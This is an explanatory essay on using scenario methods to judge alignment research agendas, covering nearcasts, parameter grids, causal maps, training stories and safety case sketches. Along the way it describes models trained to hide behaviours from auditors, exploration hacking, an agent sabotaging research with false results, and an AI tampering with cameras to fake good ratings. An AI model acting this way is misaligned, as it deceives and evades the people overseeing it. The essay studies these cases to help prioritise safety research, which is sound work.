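# Can scenario methods reliably assess an alignment agenda's theory of impact?

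## What would it mean to assess an alignment agenda with scenarios?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An alignment agenda is a programme of such research, usually centred on one method, such as reverse-engineering the computations inside a model, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or building monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Many agendas are meant for AI systems more capable than any that exist, so funders have to choose between them before they can see which ones work. To do this, funders often describe a scenario for how AI might develop and ask whether an agenda's results would help in it.

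Written theories of impact tend to be short. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, gives most agendas a "theory of change" of a sentence or a short paragraph. The entry on lie and deception detectors, an agenda with an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers, suggests that they could flag suspicious behaviour during tests or after release, help to train deception out of a model, or audit a model before release. It doesn't explain how any of these uses would change the course of AI development. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, but researchers' own accounts can also lack detail. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the attempt to understand what happens inside a model), collected 19 arguments for that agenda in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* and described the collection as scattered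 and early-stage.

### A theory of impact, step by step

A theory of impact is the chain of steps by which an agenda's results would make the outcome of AI development better. Take an invented agenda. A research group wants to build a test that detects hidden goals in a model, meaning goals that the model pursues and conceals from its developers. Written out in full, the theory might run like this:

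1. The group builds a test that finds hidden goals in models where the researchers planted the goals themselves.
2. The test also finds goals that nobody planted, in the most capable models, including models that try to conceal them.
3. The leading AI companies run the test before they release a model.
4. When the test finds something, the company holds the model back and retrains it.
5. Retraining removes the goal, and doesn't just teach the model to pass the test.
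6. The released model lacks a goal that would have led to catastrophe and that no other safeguard would have caught.

The group controls step 1 and has some influence over step 2. Steps 3 and 4 depend on managers who are watching their competitors. Step 6 depends on what the rest of the field is doing.

The first step resembles a real experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without special tools, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain largely disappeared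 among models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confession, which counts against step 2.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the investigator, which used them too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. In those cases, a working tool did not lead to better audits even within a single experiment, where no company had to adopt anything.

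*Impact stories for model internals*, the write-up of an exercise for a 2023 workshop of AI researchers, suggests several questions that make gaps like this easier to see. One is how complete the method has to be. A crude test is useful if it finds a dangerous goal, but if it finds nothing, the company learns very little, because only an extremely thorough search could show that there was nothing to find. The six steps above don't cover that case, although it may well be the more common one. Another is whether the application needs this method at all. A company worried that its model can manipulate people could train a copy to manipulate and measure how well it does, without looking inside the model.

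### How evaluators of ordinary programmes do it

People who run job schemes or regional development funds also have to judge plans before results exist, and they use nearly the same tool. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, recommends starting with a theory of change: the problem, the causal chain from resources to long-term results, the assumptions behind each link, and the strength of the evidence for those assumptions. Evaluators should test the theory with the people involved and keep revising it as evidence comes in. The guidance also suggests a "negative programme theory", a list of reasons the steps might not happen. For the invented agenda, one reason would be that a company runs the test a week before a product launch, gets an alarm, and decides it is false.

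Derbyshire's *Use of scenario planning as a theory-driven evaluation tool* describes a common procedure that works backwards from a long-term goal. Participants agree on the goal, trace its preconditions back to the present, and complete the chain. They then state their assumptions and choose indicators of progress, and only then decide what the programme should do. A research group reverses this order if it starts from a test it already knows how to build and reasons forwards to a good future.

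Large sums can depend on such exercises. Derbyshire gives the example of the European Regional Development Fund, with some €352 billion of spending over 2014–2020 by the paper's figure. The European Commission's guidance for the fund treats evaluation in advance as a check on the theory of change. The paper reviews long-standing complaints that these theories are underdeveloped, with some built on what one earlier writer called "common sense or a hunch". Derbyshire proposes adding scenarios: one in which the programme succeeds, one in which it fails and nothing changes, and others with unintended outcomes. The proposal is supported by an argument that scenarios and evaluation in advance fit together well, but Derbyshire does not test it. *Adapting and combining foresight and ex ante impact pathway evaluation* is closer to alignment because it deals with planning research. In its three case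 examples, exploring possible futures first helped participants notice effects they might otherwise have overlooked, but three examples cannot show whether this improved their plans.

### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and theories of victory

A scenario is a description of a possible course of events that people use to think through consequences, with or without a probability attached. A scenario might begin, "Suppose that powerful AI arrives within five years and alignment turns out to be moderately hard." *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post in a series on AI strategy, describes scenarios more formally, as combinations of strategic parameters set to particular values. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future.) A strategic parameter is an uncertain feature of the world that matters for the decision, such as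 the difficulty of alignment or the time left until transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A nearcast, for instance, is a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability that somebody can score later. An example is "There is a 40% chance that at least three leading companies will run a hidden-goal test on every new model by the end of 2028." The scenario in the last paragraph isn't a forecast, because writing "suppose" doesn't commit its author to any claim about how likely the events are.

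A threat model describes how AI development could lead to catastrophe. In the invented agenda, a model with a hidden goal behaves well until it has enough access to act on the goal, and by then nobody can stop it. A theory of victory describes how the world could avoid catastrophe. Convergence Analysis, the research organisation behind the series, divides it into an endgame, a lasting state where existential risk from AI is negligible, and a plausible strategy for getting there. Its examples include an international moratorium on AI beyond a certain level and keeping the defensive uses of AI ahead of the offensive ones. The hidden-goal test may be very useful for the defensive strategy, but under a moratorium that holds, the companies would have no models of the most dangerous kind to test.

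*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* justifies using scenarios, even though forecasts have the advantage that they can be scored, on the grounds that forecasting AI has gone poorly. On one set of yes-or-no questions about AI, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Scenarios let a planner look for strategies that do well across several futures without betting on one. If no strategy does well in all of them, the post concedes, the planner has to decide which scenarios are more likely, which requires forecasting.

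### Counterfactual impact and the value of an agenda

Suppose the hidden-goal test works and the future goes well. The agenda may still have achieved nothing, because alignment was easy all along or because another group would have built the same test. What a funder wants to know is the agenda's counterfactual impact: the difference between the outcome with the agenda and the outcome without it. Across scenarios, this gives a simple formula for the agenda's value V:

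V = Σₛ P(s) × [P(good outcome | s, with the agenda) − P(good outcome | s, without it)]

For each scenario s, we multiply the change the agenda makes to the chance of a good outcome by the scenario's probability, then add up the results. Here is the sum for the hidden-goal test, with made-up numbers.

| How hard alignment is | Probability | Good outcome without the test | Good outcome with it | Contribution |
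|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 50% | 60% | +3.0 points |
| Very hard | 20% | 10% | 8% | −0.4 points |

The test adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. Nearly all of its value comes from a scenario with a probability of 30%, so an assessor who imagines only that scenario will credit the test with ten points. The contribution is negative in the very hard case because the model fools the test and the company releases it with more confidence than before. The result depends as much on the "without" column as on the "with" column. If a rival group would soon have built something similar, the chance of a good outcome without this agenda might be 58% in the middle row, which would reduce that row's contribution from 3.0 points to 0.6.

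The formula holds only if the scenarios do not overlap and together cover everything that could happen. It also assumes that the agenda does not change the scenarios' probabilities. This is reasonable for the difficulty of alignment, which is mostly a fact about the technology, but less so for something like the existence of international safety standards, since a convincing test might help bring them about. In that case, the assessor has to calculate the overall chance of a good outcome with and without the agenda, using the scenario probabilities for each case, and take the difference. Classifying every future as "good" or "not good" is also an oversimplification. As *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out, advanced AI might help humanity deal with other existential risks, so the strategy that most reduces the risk from AI may not be the best one overall.

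### Four tests of reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things, and a method may be reliable in one sense but not in others. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes, match the weather, or benefit the people who use it. The first matters in alignment research because people who propose a theory of impact are often applying for funding. Four tests are useful for scenario assessments, because some evidence exists for each.

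To check whether independent assessors agree, two people can separately apply the same six steps to the same scenarios, then compare their answers. If one finds the hidden-goal test vital and the other finds it worthless, the verdict depends on the assessor. But agreement alone proves little, because people who read the same blogs can share the same mistake.

Many of the scenario's claims are about the near future, so people can check whether they come true. For instance, they can check whether companies adopt such tests or whether models learn to evade them.

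One way to assess scenarios is by whether they improve decisions. A scenario that never happens can still lead a funder to a better choice, just as a fire drill can be worth holding in a building that never burns. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because an accurate scenario can leave decisions unchanged. Testing for improvement would require comparing the choices of people who used scenarios with those of similar people who did not.

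Assessors should be well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. About nine in ten of the claims to which an assessor gives 90% should turn out true. A method that makes people more confident without making them right more often does harm even if the scenarios are good, because a funder who feels certain stops looking for alternatives.

### Why nobody can check the verdict directly

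It would be hard to validate scenario assessments by collecting a few hundred of them and waiting to see which agendas improved the outcome. Evaluators of public programmes try to measure improvement using a comparison group that the programme did not reach, which stands in for what would have happened anyway. The UK Government lists conditions that make this approach less feasible: a distant relationship between the programme and its outcome, many other possible causes, a small effect, a slow build-up, and no equivalent group to compare with. An alignment agenda can easily meet all five. For example, we cannot observe a world where the same companies build the same models without the hidden-goal test. Defenders and critics of the agenda could both explain a good outcome, and there may be nobody left to review the agenda if the outcome is bad enough.

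The guidance lets evaluators skip the comparison in very simple cases. If a project brings piped water to a village and people then spend less time fetching water, the project saved them that time. But this reasoning holds only if nothing else would have changed, and in AI nearly everything else is changing too. Past cases give no base rate either, because humanity has never been through this transition.

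Experiments such as AuditBench can test the first step of a theory of impact and provide some evidence about the second, and adoption by companies can be observed once it happens. The later steps, and the method as a whole, need evidence from companies, governments and armed forces that have used scenarios for decades, and from experiments in which psychologists gave a scenario to some people but not others. Findings on how people judge a detailed story should transfer fairly well, because the assessors of alignment agendas are also people reading detailed stories. Findings on whether scenarios are worth using are less certain to transfer, because a company that plans for the wrong future can see the losses in its accounts within a few years, whereas a funder of alignment research may never get such feedback.

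## How are scenarios used to judge alignment research?

Alignment researchers have proposed several ways to get some of the inputs to the formula for an agenda's value, V. A nearcast studies one scenario closely, and a parameter grid lists many side by side. A causal map shows how events could lead to catastrophe and where research might interrupt that sequence. A structured story sets out what would have to be true for a single proposal to work.

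### Nearcasting: one scenario, examined closely

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed nearcasting in 2022 to address a problem that affects grants and other decisions. Many actions that would help if AI develops one way would do harm if it develops another way, and it is hard to predict which way it will develop when the key events may be decades away. In a nearcast, the assessor assumes that these events will happen soon, without trying to predict their dates, and asks what people should do about them. The name is modelled on "nowcasting", as when a polling site estimates who would win an election held today.

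Karnofsky's nearcast is about a fictional company called Magma, a name he borrowed from an earlier analysis by Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build something close to transformative AI within a year. They would train it largely on human feedback, essentially a thumbs up or thumbs down on a wide range of tasks. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a rival releasing a similar, less safe one in the meantime. Little else has changed, and researchers still can't say much about what goes on inside a model.

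From these assumptions the assessor works out what Magma would need and checks whether an agenda would provide it. For example, the test for hidden goals, the invented agenda from earlier, is no use to Magma if it needs another five years of research. If the test is ready but takes three months to run, Magma has time for it. If the assessor shortens the assumed delay to two weeks, the same three-month test becomes useless, even though the research hasn't changed.

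Karnofsky chose this scenario partly because it is easy to picture. He also argued that advance planning matters most if transformative AI comes early, since people will have little time to react. Repeating the exercise every few years would show how the conclusions change, which gives a kind of feedback, though he wouldn't call it "good" feedback. He acknowledged that the weakest assumption is that a world like today's could be a year away from transformative AI, which would mean a very sudden transition, more sudden than he expected.

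Estimates of how well Magma would do depend mostly on the assessor's judgment. Two researchers who worked through the same scenario together, in a joint extension of the nearcast, reached very different estimates. One gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%. One estimated that doubling efforts to reduce AI risk would change the level of risk by 3% in relative terms, and the other estimated 0.4%. The second disagreement matters more to a funder because it concerns the value of extra work, and the two estimates differ by a factor of seven.

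### From a nearcast to a ranking of research

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research used Karnofsky's nearcast to decide which technical research to do. He asked what research today would improve the alignment plan of a company in Magma's position. He narrowed the question by assuming that a company does end up in that position, that it handles alignment sensibly, that its plan looks roughly like the one he had sketched, and that the way to help is technical research done now. He was comfortable with the first assumption but not with the second, because he thought a careless company was a very plausible route to disaster. He also considered only problems that arise within a crucial period of one or two years, and left earlier and later ones to others.

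Shlegeris then sorted research projects by the reason for believing that they would improve the plan:

| Class | Why it might improve the company's plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to go | The technique already works, and a company would use it today | Training AI systems to point out problems in other systems' outputs |
| Worst-case techniques | Once finished, it would work whatever future models turn out to be like | Theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center |
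| Gain of function | It produces misaligned behaviour in the laboratory, so that researchers can test remedies on it | Building situations in which a model does something alarming |
| Low-hanging fruit | There is no strong argument for it, but it seems relevant and is cheap | A method that took one graduate student a few months |
| Big if true | It is hard and expensive, but would be extremely useful if it worked | Interpretability |

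The classes make it easier to see what an agenda's supporters are relying on. A hidden-goal test that works by questioning the model might be usable now, in which case a critic could ask to see the results. If the test has to read the model's internal states, its supporters are asking for time to develop it, and the critic should ask how much they need.

The classes alone do not produce a ranking. Shlegeris gave his preferred division of effort between them, which he expected to change. Once researchers can reliably produce misaligned behaviour in the laboratory, cheap tricks become more attractive because people can check which ones work, while worst-case and big-if-true projects would probably run out of time. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how soon transformative AI arrives, which is a starting assumption in a nearcast.

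Shlegeris guessed that his research in the previous year was perhaps twice as good as it would have been if he had hardly thought about what the arrival of such AI would be like. But he also said that good science guided by a single sentence of reasoning ("surely it would be nice to know what was happening inside the neural nets") would probably have done about as well. This is one person's guess about his own work, with no comparison group, though as a supporter of the method he might have been expected to claim more.

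When Shlegeris published the talk, he added that he had been much too relaxed about risk in it. He thought there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called that unacceptable. He attributed this attitude partly to having treated it as someone else's job to keep companies out of such a position. A nearcast encourages this division of labour because it takes Magma's predicament as given. In the formula for V, the assessor fixes the probability of that scenario at 100%, so an agenda that works by making the predicament less likely scores zero.

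### Parameter grids

The simplest way to consider more than one future is to vary a single parameter. *Core Views on AI Safety*, by the AI developer Anthropic, varies how hard it is to make AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Corin Katzke quotes it in his 2024 review of scenario methods for Convergence Analysis. It considers two kinds of research: techniques for making AI systems safer, and ways of measuring how safe they are. In the optimistic case, the techniques help developers build beneficial systems and show that they are safe. In the intermediate case, the techniques may be what prevents a catastrophe, and measuring safety is essential. In the pessimistic case, the techniques fail, and Anthropic can use good measurements to convince others of this.

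On this account, research on measuring safety is a robust option because it has an important use even in the pessimistic case. The hidden-goal test is this kind of research, yet in the earlier made-up figures it did slight harm when alignment was very hard. The results differ because Anthropic's pessimistic case involves a test that reveals the danger, while the made-up figures involve one that a model can fool. Assessors could reasonably enter either result in the same cell. A grid makes it easy to find such a disagreement, but assessors need evidence about the test to settle it.

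Two parameters can be combined in a table of scenarios. Katzke combines Anthropic's three cases with three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek (business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about five) to make nine scenarios. Considering the parameters together can lead to a different judgment than considering them one at a time. For example, someone might prefer 20 years to five, and easy alignment to hard, but if alignment is easy, they might want the benefits of AI sooner.

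The number of scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. If k parameters each take m values, there are mᵏ scenarios. With three values each, two parameters give 9 scenarios, four give 81, and six give 729. Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through every scenario by hand at around four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law under different kinds of AI development. Their five variables gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, so they mostly examined the variables separately and left out the interactions between them.

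### Cutting 15 million scenarios down to four

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses a computer to reduce a much larger grid of scenarios. The grid has 14 parameters, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the region that leads it and the strength of international governance. Four parameters have four values each and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 scenarios.

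Their method is a version of general morphological analysis, which handles large grids by checking pairs of values. Four parameters with four values each make 256 full scenarios but only 96 pairs of values from different parameters, and the gap widens as parameters are added. Usually, a small group of experts rules out pairs that cannot occur together, such as a slow transition that is complete within two years, and then discards every scenario containing one of those pairs.

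Kilian and colleagues replaced the group discussion with a survey. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on how much impact it would have. The impact questions put some people off because they required so much speculation. Respondents rated each value on its own, and the team scored each pair of values by averaging the two ratings. Removing redundant and inconsistent pairs left 1,120. A standard clustering algorithm, which requires the user to choose the number of groups, sorted these into groups with similar scores. The team chose four groups and wrote a story for each, from "Balancing Act", in which AI develops slowly and its capabilities stay low, to "Emergence", in which a secretive programme outside the West makes a sudden leap during an arms race.

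The averaging makes the likelihood scores hard to use. Artificial general intelligence scored 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive transition scored 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. If these were probabilities, the pair could not score more than 0.51, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen. The scores for competing values also don't add up to 100%. The three timelines scored 42% (under 20 years), 66% (20 to 40 years) and 43% (over 40 years), for a total of 151%. An assessor can't put such numbers into the formula for V.

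The clustering groups developments that received similar scores, but two developments can both be alarming without being likely to happen together. As a result, the four scenarios range roughly from mild to severe, and it is less clear that each one is a coherent course of events. The writers also added some details, such as the possible breakthroughs in quantum machine learning in "Balancing Act", which were not among the values that respondents rated.

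Katzke points out that scenarios built from expert forecasts are only as accurate as those forecasts. Yet the same review recommends scenario planning because experts forecast AI poorly. Three of the four scenarios put advanced AI after 2042, so a funder who weighted all four equally in 2022 would have favoured agendas that take decades to produce results, on the basis of a survey about timelines. The survey may be a sensible basis for that decision, but its role is easy to forget after reading four vivid scenarios.

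### Causal maps

A grid shows which features of the world might matter, but not how they could lead to a catastrophe. An assessor can draw a causal map to show this. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, a group writes down events, draws the links between them, and then examines the whole map for central events, clusters and feedback loops.

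Fault trees are a more formal version that uses logic to show which combinations of events would cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe sits at the top, and its possible causes branch out below. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combines fault trees with influence diagrams, which also show the decisions people can take. The model covers how people might build an AI far more intelligent than themselves and some features of the AI itself, and it marks interventions that could prevent the catastrophe. It is well suited to judging an agenda because an assessor can find the event the agenda is supposed to prevent and follow the consequences up the tree.

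Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a leading model has a dangerous hidden goal. The hidden-goal test misses half of such models, and monitoring after release misses 30% of those that get past the test. The chance that a dangerous model gets past both is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%. A better test that misses only a quarter would halve this to 1.5% if monitoring still missed 30% of the models that got past it. But if the additional models it catches are all ones that monitoring would have caught anyway, the risk stays at 3%. The boxes and arrows are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the two safeguards fail on the same models. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this kind of dependence.

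*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, may be the most ambitious map in the alignment literature. Convergence Analysis describes it as having 26 parameters that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another. Each parameter has a smaller map of its own. The map shows a strategy's effect as a change to one of the parameters, so the threat model is already built in, whereas an assessor using a grid has to work out separately what each scenario means for the risk.

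In a review, Katzke considers the approach fragile because it takes a great deal of work up front, all of which has to be right, and because a diagram of causes and effects may not capture a process this complex and unprecedented. Katzke adds that safety engineers have been moving away from such diagrams for similar reasons. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, are more confident in them. They recommend adapting fault trees, along with newer methods, to advanced AI. They also insist that scenarios include estimates of likelihood and harm, because scenarios without them can't help anyone compare risks.

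For now, a funder who wants to use a causal map to compare agendas will have to supply many of the numbers. Touzet and colleagues found that published examples usually cover a single area of risk, such as cyberattacks, and do not trace the full path from hazard to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on such models, aims to clarify the open questions and expressly does not offer a complete quantitative model for any specific area.

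### Training stories

In the other methods, researchers start with the world and ask where research might fit in. They can instead start with one proposal for building a safe AI system and ask what would have to go right. In 2021 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed doing this with "training stories". *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"*, a reader's summary of Hubinger's post, describes them as a way to flesh out and evaluate proposals for training safe systems.

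A training story has two parts. The training goal describes how the developers want the model to work, not just how they want it to behave. The training rationale explains why the training process would produce that model and not another. Many proposals look much weaker once someone has to write out the rationale. Suppose a team wants a model that answers questions honestly. One possible goal is a model that works out what is true and reports it. The rationale then has to explain why training wouldn't instead produce a model that works out what its human raters will believe and reports that. Whenever the raters are right, both models give the same answer and get the same reward, so good behaviour in training can't be the whole explanation.

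In an earlier interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger compares three alignment proposals using four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is whether developers can afford the method, and performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system is as capable as less safe ones. The two competitiveness criteria bear on whether companies would adopt the method, a step that technical researchers can easily leave out of a theory of impact.

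The assessor gets a list of assumptions, some much shakier than others. The rationale is the hard part to judge, because nobody can yet reliably predict what kind of model a training process will produce. The method also suits some agendas better than others. The hidden-goal test, for example, is not a training method, so it would appear in a training story only as evidence that training had worked.

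### Working back from a finished safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Operators of dangerous equipment have long written them. Alignment researchers have begun to sketch safety cases for AI systems that don't exist yet. They write the argument as though the research had succeeded, then look for gaps in the evidence. This is a form of backcasting, with a safe deployment as the chosen end state.

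Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, do this for an agenda called debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human (or a simulation of one) judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty turns out to be the winning strategy, even on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do research in an offline data centre, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company would have to defend four claims:

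1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the company is using the agent, because training continues throughout.
4. An agent with so low an error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on how many errors the agent makes and how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose the agent takes n actions before the company resets the data centre, its error rate is ε, and successful sabotage needs at least Z bad actions. The agent will make about εn errors, which is around ten for 1,000 actions and an error rate of 1%. If sabotage takes 100 bad actions, the company is probably safe, but if it takes five, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, since nobody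 can tell in advance which errors the judges will miss.

Each claim breaks down into smaller ones until it reaches evidence or an empty box. For the first claim to hold, the agent must not be "exploration hacking", which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Nobody knows how to rule this out robustly, and Buhl and colleagues call it a major gap. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main way the first claim could fail, but they describe this as "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. Another blank box concerns whether small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate could change its result. From such gaps they derive five areas for research: better debate rules, experiments, exploration hacking, settings where even a few errors would be disastrous, and the link between honest answers and aligned behaviour.

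This is much more precise than a nearcast. A researcher who works on exploration hacking can point to the exact claim their work would support. The sketch also shows that some gaps matter more than others, because the argument fails without certain boxes but only weakens without others. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in settings where a few errors are tolerable. They mainly hope that companies could use earlier systems, under careful conditions, to do the alignment research that later ones require.

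As a theory of impact, though, the sketch is incomplete, because it ends when one company has shown that one system is safe in one setting. It doesn't cover whether other companies would do the same, or whether they would have found another solution without debate. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace a full set of risk scenarios, because it isn't meant to cover all the ways harm could occur. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases from the standpoint of the industries that developed the method, which use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Much alignment work instead treats a safety case as a justification written after the system is built.

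The biggest judgment is the decision to write a sketch about debate in the first place. The sketch can show which parts of the debate agenda need work, but it can't show that debate deserves funding more than interpretability does.

### Who chooses research this way?

The clearest published example from 2025 and 2026 comes from a government funder, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 2025 it published a plan to break down promising alignment agendas into safety case sketches, find the gaps, and pay researchers to fill them, including specialists who weren't then working on alignment. The institute had already suggested in *Safety cases at AISI* that mapping the available evidence would help it set priorities, while warning that the 2024 sketches would not be high-confidence. The debate sketch became the basis for the alignment part of its research agenda. Pfau explained in an April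 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, that a single team was responsible for both the safety cases and the funding.

Soon afterwards, the institute began funding research through its Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million. UK AISI reports awarding over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round. The UK government announced the first 60 grants, across eight countries, in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which said that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund.

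Applicants to the project could read a long list of research questions, and UK AISI acknowledged that many of those on alignment concerned debate and related methods. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks readers not to take the extra detail in some areas as a sign of importance, because much of it reflects what the institute and its collaborators happen to have worked on. It also welcomes proposals that aren't on the list. So the sketch probably influenced which questions applicants saw, but this doesn't show that it decided who got the grants. Even so, a researcher looking for a well-defined problem would have found more of them around debate because of where the institute chose to start.

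Other organisations use scenarios more loosely. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's Alignment Science team begins by imagining futures in which AI has transformed the world and there is a substantial risk of catastrophe. But the team made its list of research directions by asking its members what they thought was important and sorting the answers into categories. Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity*, a 2024 research plan, lists "more effective project funding" among the hoped-for results of scenario planning. Funders don't have to explain how they choose projects, so they may use scenarios more often than the published examples suggest.

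It is unclear how much UK AISI's starting point mattered. One commenter on its plan did not expect debate to work but was glad the exercise had still led to problems worth solving. The commenter suggested other starting points, such as asking what would make learning from human feedback work. If another team began from a different proposal and arrived at much the same list of open problems, funders could worry less about which agenda they sketch first.

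## What can a scenario prove about a research agenda?

Each of these methods ends with someone judging whether an agenda's results would help in an imagined future. What that judgment proves depends on the claim being tested. If a team claims that its training method always produces an aligned model, one plausible story in which the method fails is enough to refute the claim. If the team claims only that the method could produce one, a plausible success story is enough to establish that.

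| Claim about an agenda | Effect of a plausible success story | Effect of a plausible failure story |
|---|---|---|
| It always works | None | Refutes the claim |
| It could work | Establishes the claim | None |
| It can never help | Refutes the claim | None |
| It will probably help | Some evidence for the claim | Some evidence against the claim |

Funders mostly need to know whether an agenda will probably help, since many agendas could help and perhaps none always would. A success story and a failure story can both be plausible for the same agenda, so the assessor has to decide how much each should change the estimated probability that the agenda will help.

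### Looking for the story in which a method fails

In 2021 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described how he uses stories to refute proposed training methods. He wants a method that avoids "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, or in which the algorithm can't compete with less careful methods. If he finds a story, he changes the algorithm or drops it. If he can't, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, which makes failures easier to spot.

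His simplest example is an AI that watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each of its actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways the raters can't see, and the AI can use this influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real future, so the search for high ratings leads to a plan that fakes the video.

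One remedy is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. This fails in a story where the AI knows about events off camera and no assistant can get at that knowledge. Christiano then considered searching only for models of the world that people could understand with help. He imagined a counterexample in which an AI models everything as atoms and can predict the camera data without ever connecting the atoms to anything people care about.

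That story was incoherent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so the AI would have to simulate its own computer atom by atom, which is impossible. But when Christiano replaced the atoms with a model that was merely more fine-grained than human concepts, the same difficulty arose. Here, adding detail tested the story and could have refuted both it and the objection to the algorithm.

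An algorithm may still be unsafe even if nobody can find a plausible story of how it fails, because experiments could turn up problems that nobody had imagined. Christiano expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find such a story, rather than a proof of safety. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives those attempts at 25–50%.

The method also depends on what counts as plausible. Rohin Shah, who reviewed it for the Alignment Newsletter, liked it but doubted that he could apply it himself. He pointed out that one can say of any algorithm that its designers overlooked some circumstance, that the model learned a rule that fails there, and that the circumstance then arose. Christiano replied that he would ask what the rule was and why it led to disaster, and would keep asking for a limited number of rounds. He agreed that this takes discretion. Two careful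 researchers could therefore reject different algorithms, and apparently no one has tested how often they would.

### Does the worst case rule out too much?

A method might fail in an exotic story and still work on every system people build. Christiano's stories often involve networks that simulate physics or reason from axioms, which isn't what real networks learn. He answered that real networks probably do something similar as part of a messier whole, and he doubted that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. Researchers who work on the worst case can also often think of one failure faster than they could find out how a method behaves in practice, and their results don't depend on guessing what future AI will look like.

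This is a good reason to use the method to search for a complete solution, but not to rank agendas, and Christiano didn't propose using it for that. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experimental work mattered, so he wanted both kinds of research to proceed in parallel. Training on human feedback fails in his camera story, but Magma, the company in Karnofsky's nearcast, relies on it, and a modest improvement to it could help a lot there. A funder who rejected every agenda with a plausible failure story would also have to reject the hidden-goal test, because a sufficiently clever model could fool it.

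How seriously to take a worst-case scenario depends on why someone is assuming the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris argues that there are several distinct reasons for doing so and that people often conflate them. One good reason is the presence of an opponent. A model trying to conceal its goals may search for the one gap in a test, so the gap matters even if hardly any ordinary model would fall into it. Accidental flaws involve no such search, so the assessor needs to know how common the bad case is.

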